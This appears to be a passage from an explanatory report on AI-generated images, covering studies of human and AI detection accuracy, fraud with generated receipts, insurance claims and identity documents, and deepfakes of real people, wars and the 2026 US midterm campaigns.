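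Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test without seeing the material again, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly. This result is hard to apply because a person looking at a profile picture doesn't know which generator might have made it. The lessons also go out of date when a new release no longer produces the faults they describe.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, trained 32 analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. In a half-hour session, an expert showed them 50 generated images and seven real ones and explained five kinds of fault, including impossible anatomy, unworkable objects and inconsistent shadows. The analysts judged 40 pictures before the session and 40 after it. One group judged set A before and set B after, and the other group did the reverse,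 so both trained and untrained analysts judged each set.

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 points from 72%, with a gain of 14 points on real photographs. Both gains look too large. They measure how much more one group improved than the other, and the group that improved more had the easier set after the training. The published estimates imply these averages:

| | Analysts before training | Analysts after training |
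|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

On the same pictures, trained analysts scored 5 or 6 points higher than untrained ones. By the same calculation, they scored about 8 points higher on generated images and only about 3 points higher on real photographs, the reverse of the reported pattern. These smaller gains are consistent with the study's separate analysis of sensitivity, which averages over both groups. In that analysis, sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, and the analysts leaned very slightly more towards answering "AI".

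That is still a useful result for half an hour's work, especially since the analysts didn't get worse at recognising real photographs. But the images came from 2024 or earlier versions of Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and the researchers didn't test the analysts again later.

Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports that teaching people the right visual cues nearly doubled how accurately they spotted generated faces. A higher detection rate is an improvement only if people don't also mistake more real faces for generated ones, because telling them to distrust every face would also increase the number of fakes they catch.

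### AI models as detectors

General AI models can now beat people at telling AI-generated portraits from photographs. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed each of 19 models four labelled examples, then gave it the same portraits that people had judged. None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 did clearly better than people in their twenties, who got 88.5% right. About four weeks later, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol got 92.8%. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also mislabelled 15 of the 66 photographs as AI-generated.

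The paper's full title adds that the models have not overtaken people in "calibration". Kim and colleagues use the word for response bias, the tendency to favor one answer, which they measure with c (0 means no bias). People of every age group had a c close to 0, while the models ranged from −1.10 to +1.45. At one end of that range, claude-opus-4.8 answered "AI" for 87% of the pictures, while at the other, llama-4-maverick identified only 9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits as AI. Calibration usually means how well confidence matches accuracy, and gpt-5.6-sol was almost perfect on that measure.

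Over six runs with different labelled examples, the models also changed their answers at least once on about a quarter of the pictures, though some of that was ordinary variation between runs. When a model answered "AI", its explanation tended to mention overly smooth skin whether the portrait was generated or real, so even a confident remark about skin isn't evidence that a portrait was generated.

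AI models made different errors on the photographs of damage. Tan and colleagues tested four models from 2025, and none of them labelled a real photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the Nano Banana Pro images. The models were also less accurate when they reported higher confidence.

Both studies tested Qwen3-VL-235B, which classified 87% of the portraits correctly but detected just 1% of the Nano Banana Pro images of damage. The model's age can't explain that difference, so it must come from the newer generator, the change of subject or the lack of labelled examples. The models released since July 2026 may do better on such pictures, but a high score on portraits from 2025 is weak evidence that they do.

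Specialised detectors, trained only to recognise generated images, have similar trouble with new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares twelve detectors or retrained versions of them. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, the best got 99.7% right. On GPT-Image-2, from April 2026, scores ranged from 48.6% to 76.4%, though the best detector reached 95% on Nano Banana Pro, another newer generator. None of the detectors were trained on images from the generators in the test, so a company could probably improve its detector by training it on examples from GPT-Image-2, but the improvement probably wouldn't carry over to the next new generator.

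Small edits are even harder to detect. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, including receipts, documents and screenshots. The detectors did worse on these than on older collections. Some of the fakes are real pictures in which the generator changed one piece of information. If someone turns $18 into $78 on a photographed receipt, almost everything else in the picture still looks like the original. All of these detectors look for accidental traces, unlike programs that read a hidden watermark added by the generator.

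### When most pictures are real

In most of these experiments, half of the pictures were fake. The share is much smaller when a person scrolls through family photographs and news, so a picture they suspect is less likely to be fake. For example, if 20 of 1,000 pictures are fake, a viewer who catches 85% of fakes and wrongly suspects 15% of real pictures would correctly suspect 17 pictures and wrongly suspect 147.

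| | Viewer suspects it | Viewer accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Real | 147 | 833 | 980 |
| Total | 164 | 836 | 1,000 |

The viewer flags 164 pictures, and only 17 of them are fake, about one in ten. In general,

chance that a flagged picture is fake = (hit rate × share fake) / (hit rate × share fake + false-alarm rate × share real)

If half the pictures were generated and half were photographs, the same viewer would be correct on 85% of the pictures they flagged. An insurer that checks only claims it already has reason to doubt is closer to that situation than someone reading the news is.

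When fakes are rare, false alarms matter more than hits. Among 1,000 pictures that include 20 fakes, the rates that Kim and colleagues measured imply that claude-fable-5 would find all 20 but flag about 242 pictures. gpt-5.6-sol would find about 17 and flag only about 32, so more than half of the flagged pictures would be fake. A tendency to answer "real" counts as a bias in the laboratory, but it is an advantage here. However, the estimate for gpt-5.6-sol depends on one error in 66 photographs, so its true false-alarm rate could easily be several times higher.

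A flag that is wrong nine times out of ten can still help a viewer decide which pictures to check. The viewer in the example only has to check 164 of the 1,000 pictures, and misses just three fakes. But treating each flag as proof would mean falsely accusing 147 people.

How suspicious a viewer should be also depends on the harm each kind of mistake could do. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, somebody posted a generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Even someone who thought the picture was probably fake might have stopped the trains, because dismissing a real photograph could have sent a train over a broken bridge.

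### Groups and source checks

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people work together to judge whether pictures and videos are real or AI-generated. Some users post items they already know the answer to, as a test for the others. After 12 hours, a bot publishes the group's opinion and asks the original poster for the correct answer. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, analysed 285 of these challenges. The forum's "photo" label was on 179 of them, and most of the others were videos or digital art.

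The group was right 72.3% of the time. It correctly identified 95 of 119 generated items but mistook 55 of 166 real ones for generated. Individual comments that gave a reason were right about 66% of the time, so pooling opinions helped modestly. It helped less when few people gave reasons. The majority was right on 45% of the 20 posts with three such comments and 85% of the 27 posts with four or more. These samples are small, and people tend to post challenges they expect to be tricky.

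The forum also became more suspicious. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the odds that it would call a real item AI-generated grew by about 16% a month. It caught more fakes too, so its overall accuracy didn't change much. This pattern is consistent with a shift in response bias among people who see more fakes every month but don't get better at recognising real photographs.

Most commenters judged the picture by its contents, such as hands, shadows or background. Only 4% of the comments that gave both a verdict and a reason traced the picture to a source, for example with a reverse image search. But 21% of the bot's summaries of the discussion mentioned such evidence, which suggests that one person's discovery often influenced the other commenters. Elmas could not measure how often those summaries were right, because most came from posts where nobody had confirmed the answer. Source checks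 very likely help, though, since finding the same photograph in a 2015 newspaper is more conclusive than many opinions about how the hands look.

*EviScene* (2026) takes this further with an AI system that checks whether what an image shows is true, rather than whether AI made it. For a poster announcing an exhibition, the system looks for the exhibition's schedule. For a picture of a museum's opening, it looks for evidence that the museum has opened. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and false images, was about 77% both on images made for the test and on images from the web. This approach can also catch a genuine photograph with a false caption, which a perfect AI detector would pass. It is little help to an online shop that receives a picture of a customer's cracked phone, because there are no public records of the phone.

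### What laboratory tests miss

People in these experiments know that some of the pictures are fake, and their only task is to find them, whereas nobody asks them to do this online. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026) describes a study by the design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group that came closer to normal viewing. Participants saw a web page with either a generated picture or a stock photograph and said whether they trusted the company behind it. The generated pictures reduced trust only when a participant suspected AI. The article is itself AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the study's details, but the finding is plausible.

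People also look at pictures for less time outside the laboratory. Pavão's players took 7.3 seconds per picture on average, and those who looked longer were more often right. Tan and colleagues found that slower answers were less accurate. The fastest fifth, given after about 12 seconds, were 72% correct, and the slowest fifth, given after about two minutes, were 61% correct. People probably spent longer on hard pictures and still got them wrong. Neither study assigned viewing times at random, so neither can show how an extra ten seconds would affect the same person's accuracy on the same picture. But someone who scrolls past a picture in one second, without any suspicion, will almost certainly notice less than the participants in either study.

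In other ways, the task is harder in the laboratory than in everyday life. A picture online usually comes with a caption, an account name and other people's replies, and the viewer may know the place it shows. An expenses clerk can compare a receipt with the company's card statement. Several experiments deliberately removed such information, and Tan and colleagues also prevented people from zooming in.

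The same context can mislead viewers. A picture is more believable when a friend has captioned it or when it fits a story the viewer already wants to believe. Someone who dislikes a politician has little reason to look for errors, such as extra fingers, in an embarrassing picture of them, and a supporter may be quick to dismiss a real photograph. In the Nielsen Norman Group study, one participant rejected a page because its picture looked AI-generated, although it was a photograph of real people.

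## Fraud, misleading advertising and false documents

An image is deceptive when someone uses it to make another person believe something false that could affect a decision, such as whether to pay a claim or rent a flat. The image can come from an image generator, a retoucher or an ordinary camera. Mistaking a generated image for a photograph is often harmless. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a camera took the sunset on their calendar loses nothing.

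### Which images are deceptive

Restaurants now use generated pictures of food on their menus (Foley, 2026, *AI is killing folk graphic design*). A picture of eight prawns deceives a diner who is served two, whether it is generated or a stock photograph. If the dish looks like the picture, the menu hasn't misled the diner about the meal, even if nobody had cooked the dish when the restaurant printed the menu. Foley's examples look so unappetising that they may harm the restaurants more than their customers.

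An advertisement with an AI-generated fashion model can lead shoppers to believe that the woman exists and that the dress fits a real body as shown. In August 2025, the American edition of *Vogue* carried an advertisement for the clothing brand Guess with a generated model, and small print disclosed the use of AI. Readers who notice such a label can learn that the model isn't real, but they still can't tell whether the picture shows the fit accurately. If the fit is accurate but the picture is unlabelled, shoppers are misled only about the model. That still matters to readers who compare their own bodies with hers, because no real person has that body.

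Conventional retouching can also make an advertisement misleading. In 2011 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority banned two L'Oréal make-up advertisements, which showed Julia Roberts and Christy Turlington, because the company couldn't prove that the retouched photographs reflected what the products could do. Removing a crumb from the tablecloth in a photograph of a cake isn't misleading, because it doesn't change how the cake looks.

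A generated receipt for a lunch that never took place is deceptive, but AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* acknowledges that some employees use AI to replace receipts they really lost. A replacement misleads the employer about who issued it, but the purchase was real, and the employer loses no money if the amount is correct. A count of generated receipts can therefore include some that involve no theft, and it misses real receipts submitted for private purchases.

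### What image generators changed

Many payments now depend on a picture of something nobody inspects in person. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, lists photographs of passports, cheques, receipts and damaged cars. Relying on pictures worked tolerably well when a convincing fake took skill and time to make.

A person who weighs up a fraud purely on money would go ahead if

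chance of payment × amount > cost of making the fake + chance of being caught × penalty

An employee who values the half hour it takes to edit a photograph at $15 has no financial reason to forge a receipt for a $12 lunch, even with no risk of punishment. If a free image generator can do the job in under a minute, small frauds become worthwhile for anyone who doesn't expect to be caught. Most people are honest, though, so not everyone will start forging receipts.

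Readable lettering mattered most for fake documents, because a fake receipt is useless if its total is illegible. Image generators that render text correctly can also produce fake payslips, parcel labels and screenshots of bank transfers. Because each image can be different, one person can make many fakes that don't match anything already online.

### Expense receipts

AppZen has the most detailed figures, but it sells software that detects fake expense claims and so benefits from alarming numbers. It found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4o image generator. ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants, reports that the share was about 14% that September. By mid-May 2026 it had reached 70.8%, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026).

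The sums are modest. The latest figure covers 1,471 generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, totaling $148,143, or about $199 per employee. CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* reports one employee with 45 fakes averaging just under $50, and another person whose fakes totaled $12,900. AppZen's co-founder told the outlet that fake receipts remain an extremely small percentage of all receipts.

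PYMNTS reports that in a survey for Emburse, which sells expense software, four in ten US employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt. Of all those surveyed, 19% said they had invented a purchase, 15% had inflated a real one and 6% had recreated a lost receipt.

These results are hard to reconcile. If AppZen's 174 companies averaged only 1,000 employees each, the 745 people it caught would be 0.4% of the workforce. Not every employee claims expenses, and AppZen certainly misses some fakes, but these factors are very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.4% and 40%. The survey probably overstates the problem, perhaps because of how it recruited people or worded the question.

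The employer pays for these frauds. Employers used to rely on a colleague to look at the receipt, but tests by Tan and colleagues showed that this no longer works well.

Comparing the receipt with the company's card records works much better, because a generated receipt doesn't create a payment. AppZen's own count depends on software that detects generated receipts, so PYMNTS goes too far when it calls card records the only defence left and argues that the image itself offers nothing to detect. Card records don't help with cash, and they don't show whether a dinner was for a client or the employee's family. More than one in four US employees in the Emburse survey admitted to claiming personal purchases as business expenses, which requires no forgery.

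### More generated fakes without more fraud

People used to buy fake receipts from websites that filled in a template, but AI has overtaken those sites as the main method, according to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026). Some of the people who now use AI would otherwise have used those sites, so the jump from 0% to 70.8% doesn't mean that expense fraud has grown.

PYMNTS reports that AI-generated fake receipts average roughly $100 and template-based fakes average $182. The table applies these averages to a hypothetical company that starts with 100 template-based fakes.

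| Scenario | Template fakes | Generated fakes | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before image generators | 100 | 0 | $18,200 |
| AI replaces templates, same number of fakes | 29 | 71 | $12,378 |
| AI replaces some templates, more fakes overall | 43 | 104 | $18,226 |
| AI adds new fakes, templates stay the same | 100 | 245 | $42,700 |

In the last three rows, about 71% of the fakes are generated, but the losses range from a third less than before to more than double. Finding out which row is closest to reality would require the number of fakes of each kind per 100,000 receipts, before and after. AppZen could probably publish these figures, but they would depend on how well its software detects each kind.

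AppZen thinks the average is lower because employees deliberately choose small amounts, which many companies pay automatically. The average would also fall, even without that intent, if AI mainly attracted people who would never have paid for a template, since many of them would be padding a taxi fare or a lunch.

### Damage photographs and insurance totals

British insurers detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to Association of British Insurers (ABI) figures reported in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. The number of such claims fell by 2.7% to 93,900, so the total rose only because the average claim increased, by about 17% to £14,300. Hughes (2026) points out in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* that this is still below the record average of £14,600, set in 2022. Image generators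 at that time could barely produce a legible number plate.

These totals cover every kind of detected claims fraud, including staged crashes and invented injuries, and don't separate out cases that involve AI. The number of false claims fell, although widespread use of cheap generated pictures would be expected to increase it. Travel insurance fits this expectation better, since detected cases rose by 85% to 4,500 while their average value fell from roughly £3,000 to £1,900. But travel fraud totalled only £8.6 million, and more holidays or better detection could also explain the rise.

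An insurer's fraud total is easily mistaken for a total of AI fraud. Aviva (2026) detected £233 million of suspected claims fraud in 2025, a record that for the first time includes Direct Line, which it bought that July. Aviva reports a growing number of AI-generated images and altered documents, particularly in motor claims, but doesn't give a count. It also describes inflated bills for repairs, hire cars and injuries, which can come with genuine photographs. Yet OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes the whole sum to AI. The OECD says the monitor's contents are not its official views.

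The insurer Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, up from £50.9 million. Honest John's *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026) attributes the increase to doctored images, but Admiral also mentions improved detection. If an insurer goes from catching half of all fraud to catching three-quarters, its detected total rises by 50% even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

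The individual cases are better evidence that the problem exists. Admiral's investigators found that a claimant had used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged. They also found two claims for the same damaged car, with the number plate changed in the second picture. Auto Express reports that the insurer LV= exposed a false claim for damage to a van by finding the unedited photograph on the claimant's social media. All three fakes started from a picture of a real object, and Admiral calls many of the manipulated images it receives amateurish. Better fakes are presumably under-represented among those that insurers catch.

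Insurers recover much of what they lose to false claims through higher premiums, so honest customers pay too. An engineer who examines the car can still expose a false claim about its damage, but inspections can cost more than they save. If a visit costs £100 and one in 50 claims for a £400 repair is false, inspecting all 50 cars would cost £5,000 and save £400. Insurers accept photographs for small claims because that is usually cheaper for everyone, and they can keep inspections for large or suspicious ones.

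The actuarial consultancy Milliman found that even experienced professionals did no better than chance at spotting AI-manipulated damage in photographs, and that off-the-shelf detection software had mixed results. Auto Express reports that the insurers Allianz and LV= have turned to a company that analyses claimants' voices for signs of dishonesty. Research on detecting lies from the voice gives little reason to trust this method, and a claimant who is nervous after a crash could easily come under suspicion.

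Figures from companies that sell fraud detection need care. In a Verisk survey, 55% of Generation Z consumers said they were at least somewhat likely to make a "small, rule-bending edit" to a claim photograph or document, compared with 12% of baby boomers. The answers describe what people might do, and a "small" edit could mean brightening a dark picture. *AI can create fake rental damage*, from SAS, which also sells fraud detection, cites an average of £84,000 for a fake claim, nearly six times the ABI's figure.

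### Refunds and rental deposits

Online shops often refund cheap or perishable goods without asking for them back, so they judge the claim from pictures of the damage. In late 2025 a Chinese crab seller received pictures and videos of supposedly dead crabs from a customer who wanted a refund. *Wired* reported that the numbers of male and female crabs changed between videos and that one crab had nine legs. The police concluded that the customer had fabricated the evidence and detained the person for eight days.

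There doesn't seem to be a public count of refund claims that use AI-doctored images. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to shops, estimated that the use of these images in refund claims grew by more than 15% during 2025, but without a starting number we can't tell how many extra cases that means. The shop usually bears the loss. Shops can still guard against false claims by asking for goods such as a cracked phone back, but posting rotten crabs across the country would cost more than the refund.

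Sellers and landlords can use false evidence too. According to SAS, Airbnb apologised in 2025 to a woman wrongly accused of causing thousands of pounds' worth of damage to a rented flat, after first siding with the host. She said the photographs were digitally manipulated, and the cracks in a table didn't match from one picture to the next. Dated photographs from the start and end of a stay give a tenant some protection, though a dishonest tenant could alter those as well.

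### Identity papers, policies and payslips

ICAEW warns about forged receipts, payslips, tax forms, invoices and bank statements. Someone may use a false payslip to get a loan they can't repay or a flat they can't afford, and the lender or landlord loses money. The safest check is to ask the employer or bank directly, which works however realistic the image is. Similarly, someone selling a bicycle can check their own account for the money if the buyer shows them a screenshot of a bank transfer.

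Fake identity documents are more valuable to criminals, who can use a single successful one to open an account for receiving stolen money. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes identity fraud aimed at high-value goods. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, including altered or generated identity documents. Earlier that year, the news site 404 Media reported that a website was selling pictures of fake IDs for $15 each, and that its reporter had used one to pass an identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. The website advertised its use of AI, but it is uncertain whether an image generator or an ordinary template produced the pictures.

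A bank clerk can check a physical passport by feeling the paper and tilting the hologram, but can't do either with a picture. Reading the passport's electronic chip with a phone restores much of that protection, because the chip carries the issuing country's digital signature. However, many driving licences have no such chip, and not every company asks for a chip scan.

In "ghost broking", a criminal poses as a broker and sells drivers a cheap, worthless insurance policy. The buyers are victims and may also end up breaking the law. Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* warns of AI-generated policy documents and reports that cases rose by 52% between 2022 and 2024. But almost all of that rise came before image generators could reliably fill a page with correct text, so they can't have caused much of it. Aviva found a further 7% increase in 2025. Four in ten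 young drivers said they wouldn't feel confident identifying a false policy by eye, but British drivers can detect one by looking up their own car in a national database of insured vehicles.

Not all forgery cases involve AI. In June 2026 the City of London Police announced arrests in *Suspects arrested after alleged fake death, multiple false transport claims* (2026), which also mentions forged medical documents. Insurers dealt with all these types of fraud long before 2022, so a case like this should be counted as AI fraud only if investigators know that the suspects used AI to make the documents.

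### Shops, homes and charity appeals

Fake shops combine several deceptive images. In 2025 the BBC reported on online shops that used apparently AI-generated pictures to pose as small British family businesses. One claimed that a couple called Eileen and Patrick had run it in Birmingham for 29 years, but customers had to send returns to China. A picture of the couple misleads customers about the seller, even if a necklace they order matches the one on the website. Other customers receive a product much worse than the one pictured, or nothing.

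The consumer organisation Which? reports that British losses from scams in which victims make a bank transfer rose by 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, in 248,070 cases. The total includes romance and investment scams, and nobody has separated out the cases that used generated images. Banks must now refund most victims up to £85,000, though not for transfers abroad. Searching the web for a shop's pictures used to expose many fake shops, because criminals copied the pictures from real ones, but this often fails with generated images. Checking a company register and the returns address works better.

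Property listings often use altered pictures of real rooms. Adding digital furniture to an empty living room is harmless if buyers know the room is empty, but removing damp from a wall or an electricity pylon from the view is deceptive. Buyers can spot most of these changes at a viewing, though they may have wasted a journey. Tenants who pay a deposit from abroad before they arrive can't check the property first, and a criminal can advertise a flat that doesn't exist. No regulator appears to publish a count of property listings with deceptive generated images.

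Charity appeals are hard to check because donors don't expect anything in return. After the earthquake in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, scammers on Twitter used a generated picture of a firefighter holding a child to ask for cryptocurrency. The BBC noted that the firefighter had six fingers on one hand, an error that current image generators would probably not make. Donors lost their money, and genuine appeals may have received less as a result.

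Some real aid organisations have also used generated pictures of poor children, partly to protect real children's privacy. Their donors aren't misled about where the money goes, and a clear label can correct the belief that the child exists. But an unlabelled picture can still deceive donors if it shows a famine much worse than the one the charity is working on. Donors can protect themselves from impostors by checking a charity's registration and giving through its own website, but these steps don't reveal whether a genuine charity has exaggerated the suffering.

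## False images of real people and events

Suppose somebody generates a photograph of a mayor taking an envelope of cash, and some residents believe it. A year later, a newspaper photographs her taking a real envelope, and she dismisses the picture as AI-generated. At the local school, a pupil generates a nude picture of a classmate and passes it round. Everyone who sees it knows it is generated, so nobody is deceived, but the girl still has to sit in class with people who have seen it.

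The three harms are false belief, injury to the person shown, and weaker trust in true pictures. A clear label would prevent most of the damage from the fake envelope picture. It would do very little for the girl, because she never agreed to a sexual picture of herself and a labelled one would still circulate. Labels would expose the mayor's lie only if every generated picture carried one, and anybody trying to frame her would leave the label off.

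Canada's privacy regulator reached a similar view of deepfakes, which are generated or altered images, videos or recordings that show real people doing or saying things they did not. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) found that a deepfake is the personal information of the person it appears to show, even if what it shows is inaccurate. The report lists harms including psychological damage, lost job opportunities and sexual blackmail. A label could help with some of these, for example if an employer would otherwise think the picture was real. But it doesn't remove the humiliation of being shown this way, and blackmailers won't label their own images.

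### Wars, disasters and arrests

When wildfires burned around Los Angeles in January 2025, AI-generated images of the Hollywood sign in flames spread on social media. The chair of the trust that looks after the sign confirmed that it was unharmed. Fake images of a landmark are fairly easy to expose because people can check the landmark in person.

Images from war zones are harder to check. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, a generated picture appeared to show an Israeli F-35 fighter jet in the desert. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, noticed that the people around the jet were as big as the vehicles and that the sand showed no sign of a crash. The three most popular fake videos it found had more than 100 million views combined.

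After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, a fake picture of him between two American drug enforcement agents circulated before any official photograph. *Wired* identified it as fake using Google's detector, which found the company's hidden watermark in the picture. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that seven fabricated or misleading pictures and videos of the operation together drew over 14 million views on X in under two days.

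Four days later, a masked immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. People asked AI systems to remove the mask from a picture of the agent, and the systems invented a face. People posted the face with a name attached, and strangers abused at least two unconnected men with that name. Journalists soon identified the real agent, but until then nobody had a real picture of the agent's face to compare with the fake.

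The White House itself posted a fake picture that month, showing Nekima Levy Armstrong, a lawyer and protester arrested in Minnesota, in tears. The homeland security secretary had already posted the original, in which she looked calm, so reporters could show that the picture was altered by comparing the two. A White House official responded that "the memes will continue". The picture misled viewers who believed it about how she had behaved, and even those who knew it was altered saw the government ridicule her.

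### The 2026 midterms

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won easily. A voter could check in a minute whether she had withdrawn, but most election fakes make less specific claims.

Campaigns paid to show AI-made material in the US midterms of November 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October. More than $137 million was spent on them, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024, and more than 70% of the videos didn't disclose the use of AI. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives the final spending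 total and reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

An earlier release, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), explains the method. The researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking. They call the result an undercount, since a campaign can use AI without leaving visible signs. At that point, 69% of the 164 ads had no disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 per ad compared with about $350,000 for ads with a disclaimer.

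These sums measure the cost of showing the ads, not how many of them were deceptive. If a campaign spends $1 million on an ad that contains one generated handshake, the whole $1 million counts. Other ads were obvious jokes, such as a video posted by Senator John Cornyn that depicted a rival in the Republican primary as a show dog (Texas Tribune, 2026).

The AI-generated ads against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, are harder to classify because some of the words in them are his own. One from his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed a generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. In an earlier ad from a national Republican committee, a generated Talarico read out posts from X. PolitiFact confirmed that he wrote the posts but never recorded himself reading them. The television station KEYT reports that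 the words "AI GENERATED" appeared in this ad. A viewer who noticed them would have known that the video was fake and that the posts might be real, but the committee had still invented his tone of voice and facial expressions.

All of these figures are for videos, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable count of still images for 2026. The best evidence on stills is from the 2024 election. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, examined 169 Facebook posts with generated pictures of invented people. One showed a veteran with a wrongly folded flag and a caption complaining that veterans came second to student loans. It got almost 65,000 likes, comments and shares. Facebook hadn't labelled any of the misleading images. Axios' *AI-generated political memes rack up Facebook likes* (2024) reports that people shared the posts more than 476,000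 times in under four months. The researchers chose ten pages that already had popular AI pictures, so the average of 2,800 shares per post isn't a good estimate for a typical fake.

Some social media accounts present AI-generated people as real political supporters. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that the *New York Times* found at least 304 such accounts on TikTok alone between January and the spring or summer of 2026. No real person can complain that these accounts used their face, but viewers may think an opinion is more popular than it is.

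### Whether fakes change beliefs or votes

Political strategists quoted in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* say AI-made videos can be persuasive as well as quick and cheap to make. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that these videos may backfire because Americans distrust AI. The experiments suggest that fakes can change what people think of a person, but provide no direct evidence about votes.

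Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans a deepfake video of an invented scandal involving Senator Elizabeth Warren. Nearly half of the viewers believed it, but participants who read about the same scandal or heard it as audio were about as likely to believe it.

Dutch researchers led by Tom Dobber showed 278 people a deepfake of a Christian Democrat politician joking about the crucifixion. Viewers thought worse of him, but on average their opinion of his party hardly changed, which matters in countries where people mainly vote for parties.

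Warnings only partly undo the effect. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but some participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged whether the person was guilty. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that a viewer who knows a clip in a political ad is synthetic may still come away with negative feelings about the politician in it.

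Fewer experiments have used still pictures. Michael Hameleers and colleagues found that false news stories were slightly more credible with a picture than as text alone. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a set of photographs and, after a break, showed some of the people AI-edited versions. Those people later misremembered the originals more often than people who saw the same photographs twice. Videos made from the edited pictures had the largest effect, producing false memories at about double the rate of seeing the same photographs twice.

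A fake that changes what people believe may not change how they vote. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ordinary political ads in 59 experiments and found that an ad changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points on average. If a fake had the same effect and reached 300,000 people in a state with a million voters, it would change about 2,100 votes, which could decide only a very close race. A shocking fake might have a larger effect than an ordinary ad. But effects might be smaller outside experiments, where participants have to watch the whole clip and usually answer questions within minutes, while real voters can skip it, forget it or hear the other side's reply.

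### Old photographs with new captions

Sceptics doubt that image generators have made much difference to false belief. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in a 2023 article that false stories were already plentiful and that demand limits their reach. Anyone could already caption a photograph of an old explosion with today's date. During the fighting in June 2025, a clip from a flight simulator game showing an F-35 being shot down got 21 million views on TikTok. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, catalogued nearly 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the 2024 election and found that only about 6% involved generative AI.

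There is good evidence that demand affects how far false content spreads. A study of Twitter during the 2016 election found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources, so most people saw very little. Some people also share pictures without caring whether they are true. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a generated picture of a crying child in a boat spread as criticism of the government's response. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, wrote that she didn't know where the picture came from and that "it doesn't matter". Making the picture more realistic or labelling it as generated wouldn't have changed her mind.

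Generated images differ from recycled photographs because an old photograph has to exist before anyone can reuse it. No archive contained a picture of Maduro in the custody of American agents or of the Minneapolis agent without his mask. A reverse image search can also expose a recycled photograph, but usually not a generated one. Some people have also been deceived by false images they had no wish to believe, as when Network Rail stopped trains over a supposed collapse of its bridge in Lancaster.

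The sceptics' case is strong for election campaigns, where committed supporters already have plenty of material to share, but weaker for the first hours after an event, when many people want a picture and no real one is available. The 6% figure is also from 2024, and image generators have since become much better at changing one detail of a photograph from a written request alone. The sceptics' argument is about false belief, so it doesn't apply to sexual images of a particular person, which can't be made by putting a new caption on an old photograph.

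### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In July 2025 xAI gave it an image model that was better at preserving a person's face during an edit. Designers want the same ability so they can change a jacket in a photo without changing the person wearing it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X on 23 and 24 December, including those posted by other people.

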